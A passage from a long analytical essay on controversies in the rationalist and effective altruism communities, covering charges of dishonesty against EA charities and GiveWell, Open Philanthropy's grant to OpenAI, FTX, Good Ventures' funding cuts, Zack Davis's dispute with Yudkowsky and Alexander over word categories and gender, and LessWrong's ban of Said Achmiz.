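The scores do not show who was right. Hardly any voters can have known what had happened in 2017, and Alexander had told them that he lacked hard evidence. Many probably trusted him because they had read him for years, which may be a sensible reason to accept a psychiatrist's opinion about psychosis but is a poor reason to accept his account of what Vassar said to his friends. Others may have voted for his comment because Taylor had mentioned Vassar only in passing and they wanted to know more about him, which would be a good reason even if much of the comment was wrong. Anyone who voted before Alexander's update and did not return would not have seen it.

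The votes show that a former employee could accuse the community's central organisations of serious failings and at first receive a good deal of approval, but that this approval could fall quickly once a popular writer disagreed. Taylor said that readers' welcome of Curzi's essay had made it easier for her to write. The fall in approval does not prove that the community punished her, since losing points on a website is very different from losing a job or friends. But people considering telling a similar story could see both scores, and might have decided it was not worth the trouble.

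With Taylor's permission, LessWrong's team used the discussion of her December essay to test separate votes on whether a comment was worth having and whether the reader agreed with it. The team thought that threads like this one tended to go badly under the old system. Some users were unsure what it meant to agree with a long comment that made many claims. When two people remembered an event differently, one participant gave both ordinary upvotes but cast no agreement vote, because they had no inside information.

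## The charge that effective altruism's funders and charities were not honest

Unlike Taylor and Curzi, who described workplaces that few of their readers had seen, the rationalists who criticised effective altruism mostly objected to its leaders' public statements, which readers could look up. The movement paid for much of the work on AI safety, and it told donors that evidence and careful reasoning could show where their money would do the most good. In *EA Has A Lying Problem*, Sarah Constantin (2017) argued that people who made such a claim should be unusually honest, and that several of them were excusing dishonesty because it helped the movement grow.

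### Constantin's examples

One example was the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities until retirement. Another writer, Alyssa Vance, had warned that people can't predict whether this will always be wise. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, saw no problem, since he would withdraw if he changed his mind. He compared the pledge to marriage vows, which people sometimes break, and preferred a loose reading because more people would sign. He also suspected that people on the autism spectrum treat promises as more binding than others do. Constantin replied that Giving What We Can's own website called the pledge "a promise, or oath, to be made seriously", and accused Wiblin of treating integrity as a medical condition.

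Ben Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours, had written that criticism should meet a higher standard than praise because people remember it even after someone has refuted it. He advised critics to show their drafts to the organisation first. He also pointed out that public answers take time, can make an organisation look bad and may not bring in more pledges or donations. Constantin took this to mean that Todd would rather recruit people who didn't ask questions.

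The example closest to an outright falsehood was an estimate of how far leaflets persuade people to eat less meat, published by Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities. In a study with no control group, one of 486 students who received a leaflet became vegetarian. In the organisation's own controlled study, people who received leaflets ate no fewer animal products than people who did not. Constantin said the organisation had made up its figure. Jacy Reese, who defended the organisation, agreed that the estimate had serious problems but said that staff were short of time and that even weak evidence should count.

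Constantin thought these habits could produce something like a financial bubble. If people buy a share only because its price is rising, the price can keep rising while the company earns nothing. Similarly, if charities exaggerate how much good they do and donors repeat the exaggeration without checking, a useless cause can attract most of the money. A charity that excuses a lie by pointing to the good its donations will do is assuming that they will do good, and a useless charity could offer the same excuse.

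Todd replied that he was sorry if he had discouraged important criticism. He said he had wanted critics to check their facts, not to ask permission, and 80,000 Hours published a list of its own mistakes. In *Response to Criticism*, Constantin (2017) accepted that she had exaggerated his views and chosen the wrong title. "None of the things I quoted were lies", she wrote. She still read Wiblin's remark as dismissive, although someone on the autism spectrum who had argued against him did not.

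William MacAskill, who headed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the parent body of 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, admitted that people were more confused about the pledge than he had realised. He compared it to marriage, but thought it gave people a very strong reason to keep giving even when they no longer wanted to. Constantin's harsh post led Animal Charity Evaluators to add a disclaimer to its page, which quieter criticism since at least 2015 had not done. But Todd's advice would have helped her too, because she had named a volunteer and, according to one commenter, misdescribed his position. She later removed his name.

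Benjamin Hoffman, a close friend of Constantin's who had worked for GiveWell, made a more careful version of her case in *Between honesty and perjury*. A lawyer, he observed, may present only the facts that help one side because an opposing lawyer will present the others. He argued that a movement's leaders weaken the opposing side if they hold critics to a higher standard than supporters, and so take on a duty to volunteer the evidence against themselves. Todd had suggested that leaders might be too busy to do this. They could then mislead people using only true statements, like Yudkowsky's salesman with the two boxes. Hoffman did not think Todd wanted to deceive anyone. Raymond Arnold, a commenter, doubted that any community could yet meet Hoffman's standard, because it is exhausting to write or read prose precise enough never to mislead.

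Some people questioned whether honesty should always come first. Holly Elmore, another effective altruist, asked for the sake of argument whether it might be better to persuade "easy marks" to give than to persuade fewer people more respectfully. "How many lives is extra respect worth?" she wrote. Constantin counted such replies as evidence for her view. They show that some members were open to the idea, but they can't show how many, because Constantin picked the quotations for being unusually bad.

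### Trust as a track record

In April 2017 Hoffman made a broader argument. Hoffman, in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, describes a three-year-old whose parents gave her stickers for good behaviour, and who covered the whole chart with stickers herself, expecting them to be proud. He thought effective altruists were doing something similar:

1. GiveWell predicts how much good various charities will do and recommends the best.
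2. Donors trust the predictions and give money.
3. GiveWell reports the money and the visits to its website as its impact.
4. This record persuades people to trust GiveWell's staff with decisions that are harder to check, which brings in more money.

Nobody in this sequence has to find out whether the predictions came true. Hoffman called it a confidence game and compared it to Bernard Madoff's fraud, in which new investors' money took the place of profits. He added that such arrangements are not always bad.

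Hoffman's best example was VillageReach, a charity that helped Mozambique deliver vaccines. GiveWell had estimated that the charity could save a life for $1,000, and donors gave it over $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation. GiveWell later told Hoffman that it had found reasons to doubt its original conclusion, but still counted the $2 million towards its own impact. GiveWell also checked that people received and used the bed nets that the Against Malaria Foundation distributed, but did not track local malaria rates because the data were poor. In 2013, it had stopped commissioning outside reviews of its work.

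Hoffman saw the same pattern in EA Funds, which the Centre for Effective Altruism launched in 2017 so that donors could let experts choose for them. Staff of GiveWell or Open Philanthropy managed all four funds. Nick Beckstead managed two of them, including one that could give money to the Centre, of which he was a trustee. Giving What We Can described the funds on its website as "the highest impact option for donors", and later changed "donors" to "most donors". Hoffman thought that people who had joined to help the world's poorest were now being told to give their money to employees of a foundation that could not spend what it already had.

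The comparison with Madoff fits GiveWell poorly. Madoff had no real profits, whereas GiveWell relied on randomised trials and checked that charities delivered what the trials had tested, a method Hoffman himself called excellent. If trials show that nets prevent deaths and people are sleeping under the nets, donors do not have to rely on GiveWell's word alone, though they would still be right to want evidence of what happened afterwards. Hoffman's argument applies better to AI risk, where nobody can run such a trial and Open Philanthropy increased its grants to MIRI with little new technical evidence.

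A commenter replied that Moskovitz and Tuna, who supplied nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money, could question its staff and judge the early grants before they had spent a tenth of their fortune. The commenter compared them to diners who go back to a restaurant because they liked the food. Hoffman answered that a diner knows whether the meal was good, but a donor who follows a mistaken recommendation may never find out. Another commenter, Alexander Gordon-Brown, corrected Hoffman's account of Giving What We Can, whose pledge had covered every kind of effective charity since December 2014. Leaders who gave to AI safety were therefore keeping the promise they asked others to make.

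### Why GiveWell left its best charities short of money

Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, planned to give away around $10 billion. In 2015 GiveWell asked the public to support its top charities while advising Good Ventures against fully funding them, and Hoffman wanted to know why.

In 2019 Hoffman, in *Drowning children are rare*, worked out what it would cost to save everyone whom such charities might help. About 10 million people a year died from infectious diseases, malnutrition, and conditions related to pregnancy and birth. At $5,000 per life, which was more than GiveWell's estimate at the time, saving all of them would cost

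10,000,000 × $5,000 = $50 billion a year.

He thought the Gates Foundation alone could afford this for a year. Malaria killed 619,800 people a year, and he put the cost of halving that number at $3 billion, which is actually the cost of preventing all the deaths. Preventing half would cost about $1.55 billion, which makes his point stronger. He concluded that either the big foundations were "hoarding money at the price of millions of preventable deaths" or saving lives cost far more than claimed. He thought donors should treat the published figures as advertising in either case.

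Hoffman had acknowledged a more innocent possibility in an earlier summary of his argument, *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*. He allowed that the charities' work might become much less effective long before they had grown to such a size. GiveWell's own figures support this possibility. The method in its *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) implies that its top charities had about $89 million of suitable funding gaps that year. Even if all of that money had saved lives at $5,000 each, it would have saved fewer than 18,000 of the 10 million people. GiveWell had found a limited number of cheap ways to save lives, but Hoffman multiplied as if the ten-millionth life would cost the same to save as the first.

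This still does not explain why Good Ventures left half of the $89 million for others to pay. It was not short of money, and GiveWell said that its yearly budget had not reduced the amount. GiveWell's concern was how other donors would react, and it considered three policies:

- **Filling the gap.** Good Ventures waits to see what other people give and pays the rest. If a charity needs $10 million and individuals give $4 million, Good Ventures pays $6 million. If they give $5 million, it pays $5 million, so their extra million only saves money for Good Ventures.
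- **Matching.** Good Ventures gives a dollar for every dollar from individuals. This encourages them, but their choices then determine how much Good Ventures gives and to whom.
- **Splitting.** Good Ventures pays a fixed share whatever other people do.

GiveWell chose to split the funding between Good Ventures and individual donors. Good Ventures would pay for either all of the most urgent funding gaps, which came to $24.9 million, or half of all the suitable ones, which came to about $44.4 million, whichever was more. GiveWell feared that if Good Ventures funded the charities fully, GiveWell would no longer have a reason to recommend them, and they would lose tens of millions of dollars from individuals that year and perhaps much more later. It admitted that its approach was far from ideal.

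Hoffman thought a fair share for a donor as large as Good Ventures would be more than 80%. He also thought splitting misled people, who would see that charities endorsed by a huge foundation still lacked money and naturally assume the foundation could not afford to give more. He accepted that nobody had meant to deceive anyone, but called the result "funding gap theater" and suggested offering refunds.

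Hoffman had a reasonable point about casual donors, who were unlikely to read a long blog post about incentives. But GiveWell had published its reasons in that post, which a charity trying to trick donors would probably not do. One reader told Hoffman that even if GiveWell's reasoning was wrong, he had not shown it to be insincere.

With yearly splitting, an individual's gift can also save Good Ventures money. If someone gives $100 towards a gap that would otherwise stay open until the next year, the next year's gap is $100 smaller and Good Ventures pays $50 less. Reflective Disequilibrium (2016), a blog whose writer did consulting work for GiveWell, pointed out that donors had been assured this would not happen, and said GiveWell should address those assurances even if it changed the policy. GiveWell dropped the policy that year, and Good Ventures now sets a budget that does not depend on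 the size of the gaps.

Hoffman advised people to spend their money on themselves, their friends and specific projects near home. Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who writes as jefftk, disagreed in *There's Lots More To Do* (2019). He calculated that giving $1,000 to each of the world's billion poorest people would cost $1 trillion, far more than the foundations had. He also thought that people in rich countries should keep giving until preventing a death costs about $100,000. This is a good answer to Hoffman's advice, but it doesn't settle whether charities had been accurate about how cheaply they could do good.

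### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. It was Open Philanthropy's largest grant, apart from its support for GiveWell's top charities. Hoffman saw it as the furthest stage of self-recommendation, because GiveWell had once claimed only to choose charities better than other donors did, and Karnofsky was now claiming to know better than the people who ran an AI laboratory.

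Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that its grant was meant to gain influence, and that the main benefit would come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on AI safety and policy. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on safety.

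Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had identified OpenAI as one of the two most suitable organisations largely because of its technical advisers' views. Amodei and Christiano were among the four advisers who reviewed MIRI in 2016, but Open Philanthropy did not say whether they had also advised it about OpenAI.

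Hoffman said these ties were not his main objection, since people who share values often become friends. They worried him because he saw no clear and specific case for the grant. OpenAI's backers had already committed $1 billion, so OpenAI did not obviously need the money. He also feared the grant would make it look more trustworthy on safety than it was.

People still argue about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an EA Forum discussion, one participant who had reviewed messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky was all but certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, and thought it would probably have raised money and created its for-profit company sooner. Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but the participant said that a board member's influence is hard to establish and that there might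 be legal limits on what could be made public.

A sceptic compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. With these invented numbers, a laboratory with $100 million has about a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough, and another $30 million raises that to about 73%. The grant could therefore have helped OpenAI succeed even if OpenAI would have existed anyway. The defender thought the analogy was bad because investors often fund laboratories on the basis of smaller achievements.

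Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would matter, as it is now one of the leading AI companies. According to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, the OpenAI Foundation is worth roughly $130 billion, much of it from a 26% stake in OpenAI's business. Open Philanthropy was also candid about what it was buying and from whom. But it had planned to judge the grant by whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, and the participant's description of Karnofsky's work is too vague to show that. Hoffman's complaint is justified here, because outsiders have to take the value of the board seat largely on trust.

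### Sam Bankman-Fried and the collapse of FTX

In her 2017 post, Constantin had asked readers to imagine a person who knows exactly how to do the most good. This person would gather as much money and power as possible, lying and hurting people in the process, and would always put off doing good. An observer could not distinguish this person from someone who simply wanted power.

Many readers would now think of Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had gone into business to give his money away. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, became a major source of money for effective altruism and AI safety before it collapsed in November 2022. He had defrauded its customers of eight billion dollars, according to Asterisk's *Michael Lewis's Blind Side*, and he went to prison.

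In *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, Hoffman also writes that Bankman-Fried asked some of Hoffman's friends to dissociate themselves from him publicly because he was making concrete criticisms of effective altruism. His evidence is second-hand, from an account published by the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and he does not name the friends, say when it happened or quote the request. If the claim is accurate, a major donor tried to punish a critic, but that would not show that the friends agreed or that anyone else in the movement knew. Hoffman's larger complaint is that after the collapse people condemned Bankman-Fried without taking the earlier criticisms more seriously.

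The FTX fraud made it much harder to dismiss Constantin's warning about people who justify anything by the good they will do later. It gave less support to the specific charges against the charities, because GiveWell's estimates and its advice to Good Ventures had nothing to do with how FTX treated its customers. A charity can also describe its work honestly even if one of its donors is a criminal.

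Moskovitz wrote in *The Long Journey to Doing Good Better* that he obeys the law instead of deciding case by case whether breaking it would do more good. A reader agreed with nearly all of the essay but thought it left out that the community's own processes had failed to detect the problem. Others argued about this in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, which covers a book on Bankman-Fried. One was sick of hearing that effective altruists had fixed things and wanted to know exactly what they had fixed. Another replied that people had already made most of the criticisms many times, and asked whether political parties handled their scandals any better.

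### Moskovitz withdraws his support

With FTX's money gone, effective altruists and rationalists depended even more on Moskovitz and Tuna. GiveWell had recognised this kind of danger by 2013, when its *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals* reported that GiveWell and Good Ventures both thought Good Ventures should not provide too much of GiveWell's own budget. Open Philanthropy's page about OpenAI similarly warns that an organisation with one dominant funder may end up accountable mainly to that funder.

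In June 2024 Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger shared *An update from Good Ventures*, which announced that the foundation would stop funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. He apologised to the grantees for the unwelcome surprise. A LessWrong post that year reported that Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for projects involved in almost any "rationality community building".

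Moskovitz gave his reasons in comments on the EA Forum. He objected to the rationalists' "decoupling norms", the habit of judging a claim separately from its associations and likely effects. He thought it made room for things he did not want to support. He could not control which norms the community chose, he wrote, "but I can control whether I fuel it". He also said that many people at Open Philanthropy disagreed with him and wanted to keep working with those affected.

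Habryka, whose team runs LessWrong, was more critical. TimothyTelleenLawton (2025), in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, summarises Habryka's view that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted Open Philanthropy. Habryka had an interest in the matter, since his team had received money from Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz disliked the suggestion that he cared only about publicity. He said he wanted other people to fund this work so that they would share the effort of making and defending decisions. One commenter pointed out that he still gave more to their favourite causes than anyone else.

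Moskovitz was free to stop giving, and he was frank about why. But he said he objected to the community's norms, not any particular project's results, so a group could lose its funding even if the staff who assessed it thought it was doing well. This is an argument against Hoffman's wish for Good Ventures to fund the best charities completely, which would have made them more dependent on one couple. Hoffman had also suggested grants large enough to give recipients several years of reserves, and money that independent people could distribute as they thought best. Those proposals would have left rationalist organisations better prepared for 2024.

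## Zack Davis, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the dispute over words and gender

Zack Davis, a programmer who has written for LessWrong since its early years, argued that the community's two best-known writers, Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had abandoned the Sequences' account of how words work once it became awkward to apply to transgender people. The dispute tested whether the community would defend its account of reasoning when doing so risked social disapproval. Davis's complaint was the opposite of that of Moskovitz, who thought rationalists were too willing to judge a claim without regard to its social effects.

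### How a definition can be wrong

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote "A Human's Guide to Words", a part of the Sequences that lists 37 ways words can be wrong. He held that a word is useful when the things it refers to are alike in many ways, because someone who notices a few of their properties can guess the rest. He pictured every object as a point in a space with one dimension for each property. Similar objects form clusters in this space, and a good definition draws its boundary around a cluster.

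Suppose a removal firm has equal numbers of two kinds of box. Its "crates" weigh about 20 kg and hold 30 books, and its "trunks" weigh about 40 kg and hold 60. A worker who hears that a crate is coming expects 20 kg and 30 books. If the firm starts calling both kinds "crates", the worker's best guess becomes the average, 30 kg and 45 books, which is wrong for every box. The firm has not lied, but workers can now predict less from the word. A worker who looks at the box first might still guess correctly, but only by continuing to distinguish the two kinds mentally.

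The example also shows that whether two things need separate words depends on the speaker's purpose. If the firm only wants to count its boxes, it loses nothing by using one word for both.

### Alexander and Yudkowsky on gender

Scott Alexander relied on this last point in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014). He imagined telling King Solomon that a whale is not a fish. Solomon uses the word *dag* for a finned creature that swims in the sea, and he wants to know whether his ministry with ships or his ministry with horses should handle whale oil. The word would still be useful to him even if he learned all about genetics. Alexander concluded that whether whales have hair is a question of fact, but whether they are fish depends on where people choose to draw a line. He compared such lines to national borders, which cannot be false even when they are foolish.

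Alexander applied the same argument to gender. Chromosomes, anatomy, dress and self-identification usually go together, but when they do not, people need some way to decide. He thought self-identification was a reasonable choice. He had just admitted to hospital a transgender man whose distress about his body had put his life in danger. If a slightly odd boundary could save someone's life, Alexander saw "no rule of rationality saying that I shouldn't" accept it. His case is strong because the benefit may be very large and nobody has to be deceived, since a doctor who calls this patient a man still knows what treatment the patient's body requires.

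On 28 November 2018 Yudkowsky made a related argument on Twitter, which Davis reproduces in his memoir *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning* (2023). Yudkowsky was answering people who thought they were defending truth by refusing to use a trans person's chosen pronoun. He wrote that calling someone "she" is an act, not a statement about chromosomes. Changing one's name or pronoun is therefore not lying, he argued, and anyone who thinks it is lying is "ontologically confused", or mistaken about what kind of thing such a change is. He also argued that people who openly use a word in a new way are not deceiving anyone, and that others may argue for a different usage, but that is a debate about policy. He added that he was taking no position on Twitter's rules. Twitter had recently banned a feminist writer for posts such as "Men aren't women tho".

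Davis agreed that pronouns are a matter of policy. But he objected that Yudkowsky had answered only the weakest opposing argument, although the Sequences tell readers to answer the strongest. The stronger argument is that sex is a cluster of dozens or hundreds of traits, most of which current medicine cannot change, and that people sometimes need plain words for it. For example, Davis reported that a woman as strong as the average man is stronger than 99.5% of women, which matters to anyone deciding who should compete in women's sport.

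Davis also imagined a theocracy that bans people from social media unless they write "peace be upon him" after Muhammad's name. Writing the phrase asserts nothing about the world, but an atheist would still object, because a rule about how to speak can make an opinion hard to express. This is Davis's best reply to Yudkowsky because it shows that a rule can restrict argument without making anyone lie, though it does not show that Yudkowsky supported such a rule.

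### The private appeals

Davis has written about his own gender dysphoria, which he does not believe makes him a woman, and he credited Yudkowsky's writing with teaching him how to think about it. Earlier in 2018 he had published a long reply to Alexander, who included it in a list of recommended links. After the tweets, Davis offered Yudkowsky up to $1,000 to read this reply. Yudkowsky then wrote publicly that the reply was "not ontologically confused". Davis thought that few people would see this comment, which had one like, compared with 140 for the first tweet.

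Davis next asked Alexander for a clarification or partial retraction. Alexander answered that every way of defining gender had advantages and disadvantages, and that kindness to trans people was worth a little clumsiness. Davis replied with one of Alexander's own examples, Joshua Norton, a 19th-century San Franciscan who declared himself Emperor of the United States. His neighbours humoured him. Davis argued that they could easily call him "Your Majesty", but if he asked how his invasion of Canada was going, they would have to admit that they had not meant "emperor" in his sense. Alexander could have answered that trans people, unlike this imaginary Norton, know what others mean.

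In January 2019 Davis wrote to Yudkowsky again, with support from Michael Vassar, Benjamin Hoffman and Sarah Constantin. They wanted him to say either that gender was no exception to his theory of words or that political pressure prevented him from commenting. Yudkowsky did neither at that point. Davis has not revealed whether Yudkowsky replied privately, because he considers private correspondence confidential. As a result, readers see Davis's arguments in full but almost none of Yudkowsky's defence.

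Davis noticed an apparent inconsistency in February 2019, when Yudkowsky called it a "lie" to describe Alexander's blog as alt-right. Davis asked why critics could not answer that they were using "alt-right" in their own way. If putting Alexander in the wrong category can mislead people, he argued, then Yudkowsky could not dismiss every dispute over categories as a matter of policy. The comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's views about gender. Yudkowsky could reply that the label leads strangers to believe false things about Alexander, whereas everyone involved understands what a trans person's pronoun means. That distinction is reasonable, but it judges words by what listeners infer from them, as Davis wanted him to do.

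Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, gave the best defence of Davis's opponents. She told him they agreed that words should reflect real similarities, but disagreed with him about which similarities mattered and thought it legitimate to consider how well a word worked for people. Davis doubted that Alexander shared this view, since Alexander had argued from happiness rather than usefulness. He also complained that people, including Piper, answered him with side issues when they could easily have worked out what he meant.

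Transgender rationalists disagreed with one another too. Jessica Taylor, who is trans, joined Davis's side in March 2019 without accepting all his views on gender. According to Hoffman in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, she wanted people to acknowledge her as a woman only if she was one, and believed that in an important sense she was. She also criticised Davis for being willing to call some trans women delusional but hesitating to criticise Yudkowsky publicly. Ziz, after whom the Zizians are named, and her associate Gwen rejected Davis's view of gender because they believed that a trans person's gender was a fact about the brain. They therefore wanted the recognition that Alexander recommended, but on the basis of that fact rather than a definition adjusted to make them happy. Three people cannot represent trans rationalists generally, but their views show that someone could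 reject Alexander's theory and still support trans people and disagree with Davis about gender.

### "Where to Draw the Boundaries?"

On 13 April 2019 Davis posted *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* on LessWrong. He left gender out, hoping that Yudkowsky and Alexander would find it easier to correct a point about dolphins than one about gender. In *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, Davis later described the post as a "stealth reply" in which he quoted both men without naming them.

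Davis began by conceding part of Alexander's case. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that dolphins "don't belong on the fish list", but dolphins resemble fish in shape and habitat and other mammals in ancestry and anatomy. They therefore belong to both clusters, and a sailor and a biologist may reasonably care about different ones. But Davis argued that people's values only determine which properties they look at, and that which things are alike in those properties is a fact about the world. He contrasted leaving every mountain off a political map with leaving Everest off a map of mountains because one's sister died there.

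His main example was a worker whose boss promotes him to "Vice President of Sorting" with the same tasks, the same wage of $9.50 an hour and no authority. Davis calculated what happens if many companies do this:

- At first, two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and one-third have high pay and a grand title. Anyone who hears the title knows the pay. In information theory, the title carries 0.918 bits of information about pay, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.
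- Then half of the badly paid workers receive a grand title. Only half of the people with such titles are now well paid, and the title carries about 0.25 bits.

The boss meant to be kind, and defends himself by saying that everyone knows what the new title means. Davis took this defence almost word for word from Yudkowsky's tweets.

The calculation shows that defining a word out of kindness can make it less informative, which Alexander's comparison with borders had obscured, but not that kindness is never worth the loss. Job-seekers need to know about pay, but people in an ordinary conversation may not need to know someone's sex, or may already know it. Davis considered the benefits of kindness irrelevant to how people should form categories. His view is persuasive for the categories a person thinks with, but speech also has other purposes, and mathematics cannot determine how much weight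 to give them.

Nate Soares later defended a view of dolphins closer to Alexander's. In *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, Davis quotes him as calling the reasoning needed to deny that dolphins are fish "staggering". Soares argued that if "fish" has to refer to a whole branch of the family tree, mammals are fish too. His argument is some evidence that people could doubt Yudkowsky's original example for reasons other than political caution, although the wider dispute was well known by June 2021.

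### Loyalty, caution and silence

Davis wrote that Berkeley's rationalists were very good at allowing free speech, and he does not claim that anyone silenced him. He was angry at them for making bad arguments and ignoring the obvious replies. Hoffman thought Davis was too generous to them. In his view, endless small objections wore a critic down until other people stopped taking him seriously. But Davis's essay has 122 points on LessWrong, according to the site's page *Carving / Clustering Reality*. In May 2019 Davis also persuaded the moderator Ruby Bloom to leave Alexander's 2014 essay out of the site's introduction for newcomers.

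When Davis raised his theory under another abstract post that spring, a MIRI research associate objected that he kept returning to his favourite subject in a form that prevented her from discussing what he really meant. Moderators moved the resulting quarrel to a separate page. Her complaint was fair. Davis had kept politics out of his argument, so readers who guessed the real subject could not answer him openly without seeming to bring politics into a discussion of logic.

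The best evidence of deliberate caution comes from Anna Salamon, Davis's friend of ten years. In *if clarity seems like death to them*, his next memoir, Davis says he complained to her in May 2019 that the community had promised to follow arguments wherever they led. She replied that this had never been the plan in the sense he meant. She had long recommended an essay by the investor Paul Graham that advises people to work out what they cannot say and then mostly not say it. She accepted that someone could have got Davis's ideals from the Sequences, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had also warned against politics.

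Steven Kaas, another early member, defended this caution by comparing it to NASA's position on gravity, which makes its work harder but which it should not try to reduce. He suggested that a group trying to prevent human extinction may likewise be wise to avoid fights it can't win. Davis answered that the dispute was like a dead canary in a coal mine, which matters to miners only as evidence of gas. He doubted that the community's leaders would do better on AI if they could not reason correctly about a simple question that didn't matter to their work.

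The comparison works only if the leaders were reasoning badly and not just keeping quiet. Davis thought silence led to bad reasoning, because people who must avoid one truth must also avoid whatever leads to it. He may be right, but he offers little evidence that Yudkowsky's thinking about AI got worse as a result. One reader, who agreed with Davis on most of the substance, commented on *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning* that Davis's charges of dishonesty seemed "comically exaggerated" for a few passing comments.

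In December 2019 Alexander added a clarifying note to his essay, warning that bad definitions can cause confusion and help people deceive others. Yudkowsky clarified his view of language almost two years after the tweets, after Davis had lost patience and shouted at him by email. Hoffman calls this a "halfhearted Twitter concession" that most people ignored. Yudkowsky later proposed that "he" and "she" should refer simply to whoever had asked for that pronoun, so that nobody had to accept a controversial theory to speak. Davis replied that if pronouns carried no other information, nobody would care which one they got.

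Davis was largely right about the theory of words, and the clarifications support him. They do not settle who counts as a woman or prove that Yudkowsky and Alexander had been dishonest. Davis inferred their motives mainly from how clearly Yudkowsky had once written on the subject, and he says openly that he wants to damage Yudkowsky's reputation.

Davis's memoirs are better evidence of how much the community depended on a few people. He was a determined critic of deference, but he found it hard to believe that an argument had won until a leader endorsed it. He had published his own argument, yet he thought the only way for someone like him to change other people's minds was to "persuade Scott Alexander". He asked Yudkowsky for a statement "ex cathedra", a term for a pope's official rulings. He also admits that he relied on Vassar's approval for the courage to continue.

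### The ban of Said Achmiz

Davis later defended another exacting critic, Said Achmiz, who built the archive Read the Sequences and helped to create GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read LessWrong. Achmiz probably drew more complaints than any other LessWrong user. On 22 August 2025 Oliver Habryka banned him for three years and explained why in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025). In almost every one of the previous seven years, Habryka had spent about a hundred hours trying to change how Achmiz commented.

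Habryka wanted LessWrong to avoid both the culture of sites like LinkedIn, where people protect one another's reputations and say nothing critical, and a culture where people sneer at others' work without building anything themselves. He accepted that Achmiz helped to prevent the first, but thought Achmiz was pushing the site towards the second. By Habryka's account, Achmiz would ask a question that also sounded like an accusation, dismiss the author's long answer as inadequate, and then deny that he had been judging anyone.

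In one example, Hoffman used yeast in a 2018 post to show what a good explanation looks like. Achmiz put two of Hoffman's sentences about teaching side by side and wrote only "Hm." He later explained that he doubted whether adventure stories showed how people learn real skills. He also questioned Hoffman's claim that the post taught readers enough to make cider. Habryka read the comment as an implied rebuke, while Davis considered it a relevant objection. Both readings are plausible, which makes this sort of behaviour hard to moderate.

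Habryka estimated that a good answer takes about five times as long to write as a critical comment. At that rate, an author would need five hours to answer twelve questions that each took five minutes to write. He thought authors could not just ignore them, because Achmiz had written that an author who failed to answer a simple request for clarification should be considered ignorant. Habryka also argued that veiled aggression deserves a harsher penalty than open insults because it is harder to prove. This reasoning is risky because moderators are most likely to punish an honest question in the cases that are hardest to prove.

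In May 2026 Davis replied at length in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*. He argued that a forum can force people to improve their arguments only if commenters point out flaws in those arguments, and that Habryka had hardly considered whether Achmiz's criticisms were correct. Davis also quoted Achmiz telling people in 2023 to downvote and ignore any comment they thought useless, including his own.

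Davis's most damaging evidence concerned the authors whom Achmiz had supposedly driven away. Habryka had named Alexander and the writer Jacob Falkovich among them, but Alexander told Davis that he had "no direct opinion" of Achmiz, and Falkovich had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz had become entirely positive. Habryka answered that he remembered earlier conversations with both men, and that he would have imposed the ban even if no authors had complained. Davis did find several authors who disliked Achmiz's comments, but he considered only Duncan Sabien, who had withheld a post because of Achmiz, a clear example of an author discouraged from posting.

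Davis thought LessWrong already had a milder solution than a site-wide ban, because established authors could block a user from commenting on their own posts. Eight people had blocked Achmiz. Habryka replied that Achmiz publicly criticised authors for blocking people, and had resumed doing so after a three-month limit on his comments in 2023. Davis examined the remarks and thought nearly anyone in Achmiz's position would have wanted to make them. Two of the authors who disliked Achmiz had also preferred blocking to a ban.

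Other critics of LessWrong were less attached to Achmiz. Hoffman thought the ban was "stupid" but not exactly wrong. He found Achmiz annoying, but believed that people who flattered the powerful did more harm to the site's thinking. A commenter on *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* said that the site could be both candid and polite, and that people who thought it had to choose lacked the skill to do both.

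Habryka had good reason to worry about driving authors away, since without their posts there would be nothing to criticise. But he published no figures showing that Achmiz had reduced the number or quality of posts, and nobody has shown that either improved after the ban. The ban is only weak evidence that LessWrong punishes dissent. Moderators objected to Achmiz's manner, not to any particular opinion, and had put up with him for years, partly because of his work for the community. Habryka also let him reply under the announcement for two weeks.

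The ban shows how much depended on Habryka's judgement. He had considered appointing independent judges, but decided that committees tend to do such work badly and that one person should be responsible. Anyone who disagreed could leave, complain to him, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to replace him. Davis attacked the decision in a LessWrong post that received 70 points, but Achmiz could not take part in the discussion.

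## Black Lotus, the Zizians and why such groups formed

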